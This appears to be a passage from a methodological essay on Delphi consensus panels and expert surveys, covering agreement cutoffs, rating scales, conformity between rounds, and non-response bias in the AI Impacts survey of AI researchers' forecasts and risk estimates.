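Asking again about a failed statement can be useful because the feedback may persuade some dissenters. The statement may also have failed only because its wording was ambiguous, and revising it may help the panel understand it properly. But chance produces the same rise in agreement, and organisers can't tell a real change from chance if they have stopped asking about the items that passed. Schifano and Niederberger similarly note that once organisers remove an agreed item, nobody can check whether the agreement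 was stable.

Study design can limit how many items pass by chance. In the eating-disorder study, panellists rated every item in at least two rounds before the organisers decided whether to accept it, so no item could pass on a lucky first-round result alone. Only items with between 50% and 74% agreement went to a third round. Items also usually get few extra chances to pass. Diamond and colleagues found that 70 of their 100 studies stopped after a set number of rounds, and that only 23 linked stopping to reaching consensus. A study that continues until enough items pass has no set limit on the number of rounds.

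### What a percentage of agreement leaves out

Two statements about AI policy can pass the same 75% agreement cutoff despite very different levels of opposition. If 200 experts rate each statement from 1 to 9, with 7 to 9 counting as agreement, both pass when 150 experts agree. On the first, the other 50 might choose a middle score because they have no strong view. On the second, the other 50 might choose 1 because they think the policy would be dangerous. A table of agreement percentages would show no difference, but a government adopting the second policy would face determined opposition from a quarter of the experts it had consulted.

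Ranking statements by percentage agreement can put them in the wrong order. If ratings of 7 or higher count as agreement and the cutoff is 75%, a statement that 74 of 100 panellists rate 9 and the other 26 rate 6 fails with a mean of 8.2. A statement that 76 rate 7 and the other 24 rate 1 passes with a mean of 5.6.

A common rule in studies of core outcomes deals with part of this problem by setting a limit on opposition. *Standardised outcomes in nephrology*, the protocol for a study of kidney dialysis, sets it out in full for a scale from 1 to 9:

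- An outcome is in if at least 70% of participants rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3.
- It is out if at least 70% rate it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7 to 9.
- Every other pattern counts as no consensus.

Under this rule, the first AI statement passes because 75% agree and nobody is opposed. The second fails because 25% are opposed. The rule also makes rejection a separate result. Under a simple agreement cutoff, a statement that 80% of the panel rejects and one that splits the panel in half both count as lacking consensus.

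The rule that limits opposition also sets a lower bar for agreement, 70% where many studies use 75%, and in practice the lower bar can matter more. In the two child-health panels, the 70%/15% rule applied to all participants passed 27 and 24 outcomes, while a plain 75% rule passed 25 and 21. The lower bar added more outcomes than the limit removed, possibly because participants in such studies rarely rate an outcome as unimportant. On a divided subject, the limit would exclude more.

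Chance and single votes affect the 15% limit on opposition as they do any other cutoff. In a panel of 100 where 72 people agree, 14 oppose and 14 are in the middle, there is consensus to include the outcome. If two people in the middle decide to oppose it, there is no consensus, even though the same number agree as before.

The limit also doesn't show who the opponents are. Suppose a panel consists of 90 engineers and 10 lawyers, and every lawyer opposes a statement about liability that every engineer supports. Opposition is 10%, so the statement passes, even though the lawyers know the law best. Applying the rule to each group separately, as the neonatal team did, would prevent this, but it would shorten the lists and give small groups a veto. For *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs*, the organisers decided beforehand to drop the separate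 requirement for any group with fewer than 12 members, so that a few people could not block a consensus.

### What counts as agreeing

The percentage of panellists who agree depends on which answers the organisers count as agreement. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 8 of 20 panellists choose "strongly agree", 8 choose "agree", 3 are neutral and 1 disagrees. Agreement is 40% if only the top answer counts and 80% if the top two do. Among the 287 health studies, Schifano and Niederberger counted 40 that required a share of the panel to choose a single point on the scale and 129 that added neighbouring points together. For another 35, they could not tell which points the organisers had counted.

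Counting one more point on the rating scale as agreement can outweigh a higher percentage cutoff. In the reanalysis of the child-health panels, 21 newborn outcomes passed when 75% had to choose 7 to 9, but 44 passed when 80% had to choose 6 to 9. Researchers who drew up a guideline for reporting Delphi studies, described in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, kept items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 out of 7. Had they also counted 5, the test would have been easier to pass at the same 75%.

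The length and labels of the rating scale also affect which items reach the cutoff. Lange and colleagues had each patient rate all 19 goals on three scales, in random order, so differences between the scales can't come from differences between people. In the first survey, 14 goals passed the 75% cutoff on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. Six goals passed on all three scales, four failed on all three, and the other nine passed on some but not others. Muscle strength, for example, scored 79% on the three-point scale, 61% on the five-point scale and 93% on the nine-point scale.

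The gap between the two scales widened as the cutoff rose. At 60%, 14 goals passed on the five-point scale and 18 on the nine-point scale. At 80%, 1 goal passed on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. With an 80% cutoff, the choice of scale would have determined whether a team reported that patients agreed on almost nothing or on most of the list.

Much of this difference probably comes from what the top answers meant. On the three-point scale, the top answer was "main goal", which the researchers explained as a result without which the operation would have failed. On the five-point scale, only "very important" counted, not "somewhat important". On the nine-point scale, 7, 8 and 9 all counted, and the questionnaire labelled all three "important". A patient who thought muscle strength was important but not very important could therefore help it pass on the nine-point scale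 and fail on the five-point scale. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of points from that of the wording, but organisers choose both together, so the combined effect is what matters for published results.

*Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (2019) describes a smaller experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 57 participants in a study of skin damage from incontinence to rate 58 outcomes on either a three-point or a nine-point scale. The nine-point group rated 24 outcomes as critical, and the three-point group rated 13. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so some of the gap may be due to chance differences between the groups. However, the knee study found a gap in the same direction when the same people used both scales. The researchers suggested using a nine-point scale to narrow down a long list before a meeting and a three-point scale for the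 final decision.

### What fixing the cutoff in advance achieves

Defenders of cutoffs can point out that panels have to choose. No trial can measure all 114 outcomes on the neonatal team's list, and a guideline has to recommend a treatment or leave it out. Any rule that turns graded opinions into yes or no will treat some nearly identical items differently. An arbitrary cutoff that everyone knows beforehand is still fairer than judging item by item, and organisers who have committed to it can't move it to keep an item they favour.

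The freedom to choose a cutoff after seeing the data is a strong argument against the 44 studies in Diamond and colleagues' sample that claimed consensus without setting a threshold in advance. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, argue that researchers who don't register their analysis in advance can search the data for a consensus and report it selectively. In the child-health panels, an organiser using only published rules could have reported anything from 5 to 44 agreed outcomes for newborn care and cited a precedent for each result. Lange and colleagues also support fixing analysis plans in advance.

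Choosing the cutoff after seeing the answers also makes a statement more likely to pass by chance. On the panel of 20, a statement that 70% of all experts agree with passes a fixed cutoff of 75% in 42% of cases. If the organisers can lower the cutoff to 70% after seeing the answers, it passes in 61%. Fixing the cutoff in advance prevents that increase but not the original 42%, which depends on the size of the panel and how close agreement among all experts is to the cutoff.

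A fixed cutoff also doesn't prevent the bias from repeated voting. The Italian team set its threshold in advance and planned to re-vote only the items that failed to reach it. An organiser can follow such a plan exactly and still publish too many agreements, because re-voting only the failures can add mistaken agreements but never remove them. Fixing the number of rounds limits this bias.

Organisers can commit in advance to a rule that also caps the share of panellists who disagree. This captures some of the opposition that an agreement percentage alone hides, and it stops organisers from deciding later that a hostile minority was unimportant. But a yes-or-no result still doesn't distinguish 76% agreement from 98%. Readers can see that difference only if the organisers publish how many people chose each answer.

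Registering a cutoff in advance helps least with the choice of rating scale. Two honest teams could register the same 75% cutoff and get different results from the same patients, with one reporting 6 agreed goals on a five-point scale and the other reporting 15 on a nine-point scale. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that the second team's patients agreed far more.

How much these choices matter depends on how many items fall near the cutoff, because items with strong agreement, or clearly without it, get the same result under almost any reasonable rule. In the psychology study, the organisers had required 75% agreement in every large enough group except students. When they reran the analysis with students included and required all four groups to agree, every item kept its status. In the knee study, the goal of a stable joint passed on every scale and in both surveys, while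 the goal of sexual activity failed every time.

How the list is used also matters. In the child-health projects, items that passed went on to a meeting, where people could still remove them. An item that narrowly passed by luck would have taken some discussion time, but one that narrowly failed might never have been discussed. When a panel publishes its list directly as expert consensus, no later meeting removes the items that passed by luck.

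## Why do answers move together between rounds?

Answers on a Delphi panel usually draw closer together between rounds, whatever agreement cutoff the organisers have chosen. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers shrank with every round in most of RAND's experiments. But the two camps in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly moved toward each other on AI. When agreement rises, dissenters may have left, or the panellists who stayed may have learned from one another or given way to the majority.

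### Separating dropout from changed minds

Organisers who can link each panellist's answers across rounds can split any rise in agreement into two parts:

rise = (completers' first-round agreement − all starters' first-round agreement) + (completers' last-round agreement − completers' first-round agreement)

The first bracket measures dropout because it compares different sets of people in the same round, and the second measures changes of mind because it compares the same people in different rounds.

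The hypothetical panel on AI kept 85% of its agreers and 55% of its dissenters, leaving 152 of 200 people, 33 of them dissenters. Suppose 11 of those 33 switch after reading the feedback and nobody switches the other way.

| | Agree | Panellists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All starters, first round | 140 | 200 | 70.0% |
| Completers, first round | 119 | 152 | 78.3% |
| Completers, last round | 130 | 152 | 85.5% |

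Agreement rose by 15.5 points, of which 8.3 came from dropout and 7.2 from panelists changing their minds. A reader who sees only the top and bottom rows would probably attribute the whole rise to the feedback.

The split doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. If all 60 dissenters had stayed and a third had switched, the same share as among those who did stay, agreement would have reached 80%. On that assumption, dropout added 5.5 points to the final figure rather than 8.3. But the people who left may have been harder to persuade than those who stayed.

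The part due to people changing their minds is a net figure, too. A gain of 11 people who agree could be 11 switching to agreement, or 15 switching to it and 4 switching away. It also includes the ordinary wavering that Lange and colleagues found when patients answered the same questions twice without feedback.

Few studies publish the middle row, and none of the studies that Sinha and colleagues reviewed reported every round in full. Even research on why panellists change their scores can leave it out. For example, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, compared the first two rounds of three panels that chose outcomes for cancer trials.

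| Panel | Answered round 1 | Answered round 2 | Attrition | Outcomes reaching consensus, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 182 | 147 | 19% | 12 | 14 |
| Gastric cancer | 952 | 662 | 31% | 11 | 13 |
| Prostate cancer | 174 | 158 | 9% | 9 | 13 |

Fish and colleagues attribute the increases to changed scores. The panel that lost the fewest people gained the most agreed outcomes, which is easier to explain by changed scores than by dropout. But three panels are too few to be sure, and one of the anal cancer panel's two extra outcomes was new to the second questionnaire. Without separate first-round results for the people who stayed, nobody can tell how much of each increase came from dropout.

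### What panellists say changed their minds

Most people who stayed on these panels changed at least one score, including 97% on the anal cancer panel, 84% on the gastric and 92% on the prostate. Many also moved a score into a different category ("not important", "important but not critical" or "critically important"). The researchers asked people why and could classify 2,068 of the 2,298 replies.

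The most common reason for changing an answer, given in 23% of the classified replies, was having had time to reflect. The second most common, at 21%, was what Fish and colleagues call vicarious thinking, which means considering an outcome from someone else's point of view. About two-thirds of the vicarious replies, 291 in all, mentioned other panellists' scores. These made up 14% of all classified reasons. Most of the other reasons, such as the effect of a symptom on daily life or a change in the person's own health, could have come up in a second questionnaire without feedback.

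When panellists named the group whose scores had influenced them, they most often named the patients. Health professionals gave vicarious reasons more often than patients did (48% to 13% on the anal cancer panel and 18% to 6% on the gastric one). A surgeon who raises a score because patients rated the outcome highly has learned what patients care about, which is one reason to put both on the same panel.

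These replies probably understate conformity. Someone who moved a score just to join the majority may not realise it, or may prefer to write "I had time to think". Fish and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Many people also gave no reason. On the gastric cancer panel, only 191 of the 494 people who moved a score across a boundary explained any of their changes. That panel supplied 72% of the classified replies, so the pooled percentages mostly describe its members.

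### Sackman's charge

Sackman (1974) thought that pressure to conform explained most of the agreement in Delphi panels. His *Delphi Assessment*, a harsh critique that RAND itself published, distinguished authentic consensus, which people reach by sharing information and arguing opposing cases, from specious consensus, which they reach by finding out where the majority stands and moving there.

Sackman argued that ordinary Delphi procedure produces specious consensus. Answers in the first round are independent, but the organisers then show everyone the median. Panellists know that the organisers will publish the final median as the best estimate, so seeing the median in effect gives them the "correct" answer. By the third or fourth round, holdouts face another tedious pass through the same questions, and "even die-hards are inclined to yield". Sackman also cited a finding by Dalkey that medians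 alone produced as much consensus as medians with reasons attached. He implied that the reasons should have made a difference if panellists were learning from them.

His main analogy was a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift. People who watched it alone gave very different estimates of how far it moved. Once they heard one another's estimates, they settled on a common figure within a few sessions, although the light had never moved. Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds.

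The analogy is strongest where panellists have little to go on. A radiologist rating contrast agents can draw on clinical experience, but long-range forecasters often have little more to guide them than someone in a dark room. Sackman cited a 1971 study by the engineer Paul Baran of demand for home computer services, in which first-round estimates of the average cashless transaction ranged from one cent to 100 dollars.

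After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until experiments had validated it. He conceded that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

Sackman's critique angered Delphi's supporters. Olaf Helmer called it vituperative and blamed it largely on misconceptions, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an issue to replies in 1975. In one, Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were badly run but argued that this was a case against those studies, not the method. His reply answers Sackman's complaints about vague questions and carelessly chosen experts. It is weaker against the complaint about pressure, because even well-run Delphi studies show panellists the group's answer.

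### Experiments with false feedback

Researchers can measure the pull of a majority by showing participants made-up group ratings. In an experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, included in Linstone and Turoff's handbook, 21 participants rated nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. They broadly agreed that keeping costs down was fairly important, giving it an average rating of 6.14. The researchers then showed them false group ratings for that goal, with a much lower average and no reasons attached.

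Several participants lowered their ratings in the next round. When the researchers went back to showing the real answers, the ratings returned most of the way, to an average of 5.86 in the fourth round. Scheibe and colleagues concluded that most participants wanted to be close to what they took to be the consensus. However, they tested only one item and had no comparison group. The return also doesn't prove that people had kept their private views, since the true feedback by then pointed toward the original ratings too.

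A questionnaire at the end suggested that some of the agreement was shallow. Participants who had moved closest to the majority were less satisfied with the process and less likely to say the feedback had helped them exchange ideas. The researchers worried that anonymity lets people give in "only on paper" and return to their old views when someone tries to act on the results.

Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, gave false group answers to people with a background in mathematics who were estimating the areas of irregular shapes. They knew enough to make reasonable estimates on their own, yet most moved their estimates toward the false figure.

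Moving toward a majority can still be sensible, even for an expert who hears no reasons. Suppose that each expert gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that the experts answer independently. One expert says yes, then learns that seven of ten colleagues said no. Counting the expert's own answer, the vote is seven to four for no. Each vote in the margin of three multiplies the odds that no is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are therefore 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%, so the expert should switch.

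But the calculation works only once. If the other yes-voters switch for the same reason, the next feedback shows ten or eleven votes for no, but this larger majority contains no new evidence because it still rests on the original eleven independent opinions, which split seven to four. A policymaker who reads that all eleven experts agree will be much too confident.

Some movement toward the middle involves no influence. In the transport experiment, about 15% of people who had chosen the most common rating changed it by the next round, and the further someone was from that rating, the more likely they were to move toward it. Chance also produces the second pattern, because a person who gives an unusually high score one day will tend to give a more ordinary one on another. But random changes also move some people away from the middle. If these changes are equally large in every round, the overall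 spread stays about the same, so a spread that keeps shrinking needs another explanation.

### Changing whose answers people see

Deceiving panellists in a real study would ruin it, but organisers can randomly vary which true answers they show. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) did this in three studies in which patients and health professionals rated items about surgery from 1 to 9. Half the participants saw only their own group's average ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings separately.

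Both halves changed their ratings about equally often, on around half the items, or over three-quarters among the professionals in the oesophageal study. The average change was between 0.8 and 1.7 points whichever feedback they saw, but the direction of the changes differed. The table gives the percentage of items that patients and professionals both kept or both dropped after the second round.

| Study | Saw own group's ratings | Saw both groups' ratings |
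|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

Because Brookes and colleagues assigned the feedback at random and similar numbers dropped out of each half, dropout probably doesn't explain these gaps. The oesophageal comparison is weaker than the other two because the two halves did not all rate the same items. The effect was consistent but modest. In the colorectal study, patients' and professionals' ratings of an item differed by an average of 0.54 points among those who saw only their own group's answers and 0.42 among those who saw both groups' answers.

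Some items fit the idea that people move toward the answers they see. Patients in the colorectal study first rated passing blood at 7 on average, while professionals rated it at 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. But the number of lymph nodes removed showed the opposite pattern. Professionals had rated it higher than patients had, but patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential (56% against 74%). With just over 40 patients in each half, some of these gaps are probably due to chance.

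Everyone who answered again in these trials had received feedback, so the trials can't show how much of the re-rating came from simply being asked twice. The prostate cancer study that Fish and colleagues drew on also randomised the type of feedback, and its organisers found no evidence that the type mattered. This may be because the panel already agreed on most items in the first round, or because its patients, who were two-thirds of the participants, paid little attention to other people's scores.

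Another experiment comes closer to separating the effect of arguments from that of majority pressure. Meijering and Tobi, whose work Brookes and colleagues describe, gave some panellists only the reasons behind the group's answers and gave others both the reasons and the statistics. Both sets changed their opinions to a similar degree, but those who saw only the reasons ended up agreeing less. Seeing the statistics therefore seems to draw answers together more than reading the arguments alone does.

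### Does the movement make answers more accurate?

Psychologists distinguish normative influence, the wish to fit in with a group, from informational influence, the effect of learning what others know. Only informational influence gives much reason to expect better answers. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether panellists who change their minds move toward it.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe their 1996 experiment comparing three ways of running later rounds. One set of participants answered again with no new information, another saw the group's means and medians, and a third saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to be toward the right answer. The other two sets made larger changes without a comparable gain. Rowe and Wright concluded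 that informational influence, the effect of seeing other people's reasons, is weaker but more useful.

An earlier RAND experiment found something similar. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions. When participants received a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles, they changed more answers and were significantly more accurate. More detailed statistics about the group's answers did not improve on the median and quartiles.

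A narrower spread does not by itself mean a more accurate forecast. Suppose five panellists forecast that an event will happen in 2030, 2036, 2040, 2050 and 2070, and in the next round each moves halfway toward the median. Their forecasts become 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2055. The range has halved from 40 years to 20, but the median is still 2040. If the event happens in 2050, the median is still ten years too early, although the panel looks more certain. The forecast improves only if the median moves toward the correct date, for instance because a panellist with better information held firm and explained why.

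Answers sometimes move toward the truth even when panelists see no written reasons. In experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, RAND found that how far people changed their answers depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median. People with some knowledge keep their answers, while those who are guessing move toward them. In a study by Jolson and Rossow that Rowe and Wright review, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them.

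Delphi has usually been more accurate than averaging people's separate answers. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which it did better, two in which it did worse and two ties. But they also report studies in which groups that received feedback did no better than people who just answered again, or did worse. Many of these experiments used students and gave them only averages as feedback, so they may understate how well real experts who exchange arguments would do.

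When a panel is asked what ought to be done, researchers have no true answer to check its changes of opinion against. They can only judge whether the conditions favoured learning. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and its minority views are protected. Anonymity does not guarantee that protection. Bolger and Wright find in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists still face pressure toward the majority view when nobody knows whose answer is whose, and that they may read a colleague's confidence as a sign of status though it is a poor guide to expertise.

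## Who answers surveys about when advanced AI will arrive?

Most widely quoted forecasts of when AI will match human workers come from one-time surveys, whose main weakness is self-selection. The organisers email thousands of researchers, most never reply, and nobody knows what the ones who don't reply think.

### How much the missing answers can matter

The size of the non-response bias depends on how many people did not answer and on how different their answers would have been. If *r* is the response rate, *A* the average among those who answered and *N* the average the others would have given, the average for everyone invited is *rA* + (1 − *r*)*N*. Subtracting this from *A* gives the error:

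bias = (1 − *r*) × (*A* − *N*)

Suppose 15% of the invited researchers answer a survey, and 40% of those who answer call some risk serious, while 30% of the rest would have done so. The share among everyone invited is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 30% = 31.5%. The survey result is 8.5 points too high, which is the 85% nonresponse rate times the 10-point gap between the two groups. The table gives the error, in percentage points, for other combinations.

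| Response rate | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Inviting more people doesn't reduce the bias, because the number of answers isn't in the formula for it. With almost 3,000 answers, chance alone rarely moves a percentage by more than two points either way, but the bias is just as large.

The organisers know *r* and *A* but not *N*. Without any assumption about *N*, the true share in the example could be anywhere from 6% (if no non-respondent calls the risk serious) to 91% (if every non-respondent does). Neither extreme is believable, but only evidence about non-respondents can narrow the range.

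### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 edition. AI Impacts summed up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

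*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition of the survey. The organisers listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15% of the remaining 18,459.

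AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. The organisers put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

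The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open it. This only partly hid the subject, because the email included the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier editions of the survey.

The organisers defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

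They also asked respondents to imagine that such machines would exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about risk.

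| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by people's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is a case of the second, yet its median in the second row is twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the answers show how loosely respondents hold such numbers. The figures also don't measure belief in literal extinction, since a respondent could have had permanent disempowerment in mind.

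### Questions that few people saw

Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about the next 100 years, mainly because most of them never saw it. To keep the survey short, the organisers showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Because the selection was random, it makes the result noisier but does not bias it.

Skipping questions by choice can bias the results, because people who think a question is silly may be the ones who skip it. Respondents rarely skipped questions in the 2023 survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped one, about when AI could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90%. About 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey.

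Katja Grace worked out the worst case in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. If the 5% who left early were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

The 2022 edition was more exposed to this problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished. If the 27% who dropped out had been the least worried, the true median on a question at the end would lie at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers.

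About 15% of people who looked at the 2023 survey questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts considers the possible bias small.

### Comparing people who answered with people who did not

Grace and colleagues could not ask non-respondents for their opinions, so they compared the backgrounds of people who had and had not answered. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, citations, career stage and type of employer. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%.

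Uneven response rates bias the results only if the groups hold different views. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Since people in Asia responded less often, correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier and the estimated risk of extinction slightly higher, the opposite of what critics of the survey suspect.

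Seniority made little difference when measured by citations. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations. But the share was lower among people with more experience in the field, at 51.4% for those with at least ten years and 48% for those with at least twenty.

As with the British radiologists, people who answer a survey and people who don't can have similar backgrounds but different opinions. Researchers who delete the invitation may be the ones who think the risk is zero.

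The organisers looked for signs that campaigners had dominated the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary researchers think, because uninterested researchers who answered may differ from those who did not.

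For the 2024 edition, the organisers added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands invited. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### The dispute over a 15% response rate

In January 2024, AI Impacts posted a summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. A reader called "lilly" objected that the survey's 15% response rate was too low to rule out bias. The reader argued that many AI researchers seemed unconcerned about risk, and that these researchers were the least likely to have opened the survey. Leading medical journals ask for response rates of 60% or more.

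The organisers defend their 15% response rate as normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A survey of AI researchers published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited in a similar way, got 4%. This doesn't answer the critic, because a low response rate exposes a survey to non-response bias even if it is normal for a survey of that size.

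But meeting the medical journals' 60% rule doesn't guarantee an accurate survey either. In the table of errors, a survey with a 60% response rate and a 20-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is off by 8 points, about as much as one with a 15% response rate and a 10-point gap. Judging a survey's error requires an estimate of the gap, whatever the response rate.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how much self-selection could have skewed one survey of AI researchers. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%. Christiano found a ratio of three, or even two, implausibly large, because the invitation was about progress in AI, not risk. The largest differences in response rate between demographic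 groups were around a factor of 1.5. With a ratio of that size, the true share would be about 30% if worried researchers were more likely to respond and about 50% if they were less likely.

The calculation works the same way as the one for unequal retention between Delphi rounds. The odds among respondents are 40 to 60. Dividing them by 1.5 gives 31%, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 50%.

The same arithmetic supports the critic more strongly when applied to the survey's most quoted number, the median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, than it does in Christiano's example. Among respondents, 57.8% gave 5% or more. If people who would give 5% or more were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others, their share of everyone invited would be only half, and with any higher ratio the median would fall below 5%. In terms of the bias formula, non-respondents would have to be about nine percentage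 points less likely than respondents to give 5% or more, a difference no larger than the demographic ones that Christiano treated as ordinary. There is no evidence that this difference exists, and it could run the other way, but "at least 5%" is less secure than the organisers suggest when they call only massive bias a threat.

A 2019 survey described by Grace and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Its organisers invited 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 (20%) answered. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That survey took place four years earlier, before ChatGPT, so the lower median could reflect the date as much as who answered. But the 2016 and 2022 editions of the Expert Survey both had medians of 5%.

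The critic in the forum discussion proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. If 30% of this smaller sample replied, the payments would total $120,000, compared with about $139,000 for paying 2,778 people $50 each. Grace replied that the team had tried offering $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic doubted this but accepted that a higher payment might not raise the rate much.

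Even if the proposal had worked, a response rate of 30% would have removed little of the bias. With a 10-point gap between respondents and non-respondents, the error would have fallen from 8.5 points to 7, while the margin of chance error would have grown from about 1.9 points to 2.8 because there were fewer answers. A smaller, better-paid sample would be a more useful test. If people who answer only for a high payment give the same forecasts as people who answer for $50, the remaining non-respondents probably don't differ much either. AI Impacts concedes that the team could do this by paying some people much more than $50.

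### Wording moves the date further

Self-selection is probably not the largest source of error in the dates. The organisers asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, and others about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two ideas are close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, self-selection cannot explain the 69-year gap.

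Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about tasks and the question about occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the other, followed questions about specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

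The organisers also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first form and 34 years away under the second.

Only one measured difference in response rates clearly affects the forecast dates. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and researchers educated there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the average by less than two years, however many of them there are. Self-selection could produce an error as large as the gap between the task and occupation forecasts only if nonrespondents' forecasts differed from respondents' by about 80 years on average.

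Risk estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave probabilities of AI-caused extinction almost a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI researchers may be less affected, but nobody knows by how much.

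### The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the organisers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047, a date that no respondent gave.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers using different methods. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, fitted curves flexible enough to pass through all three points, and took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

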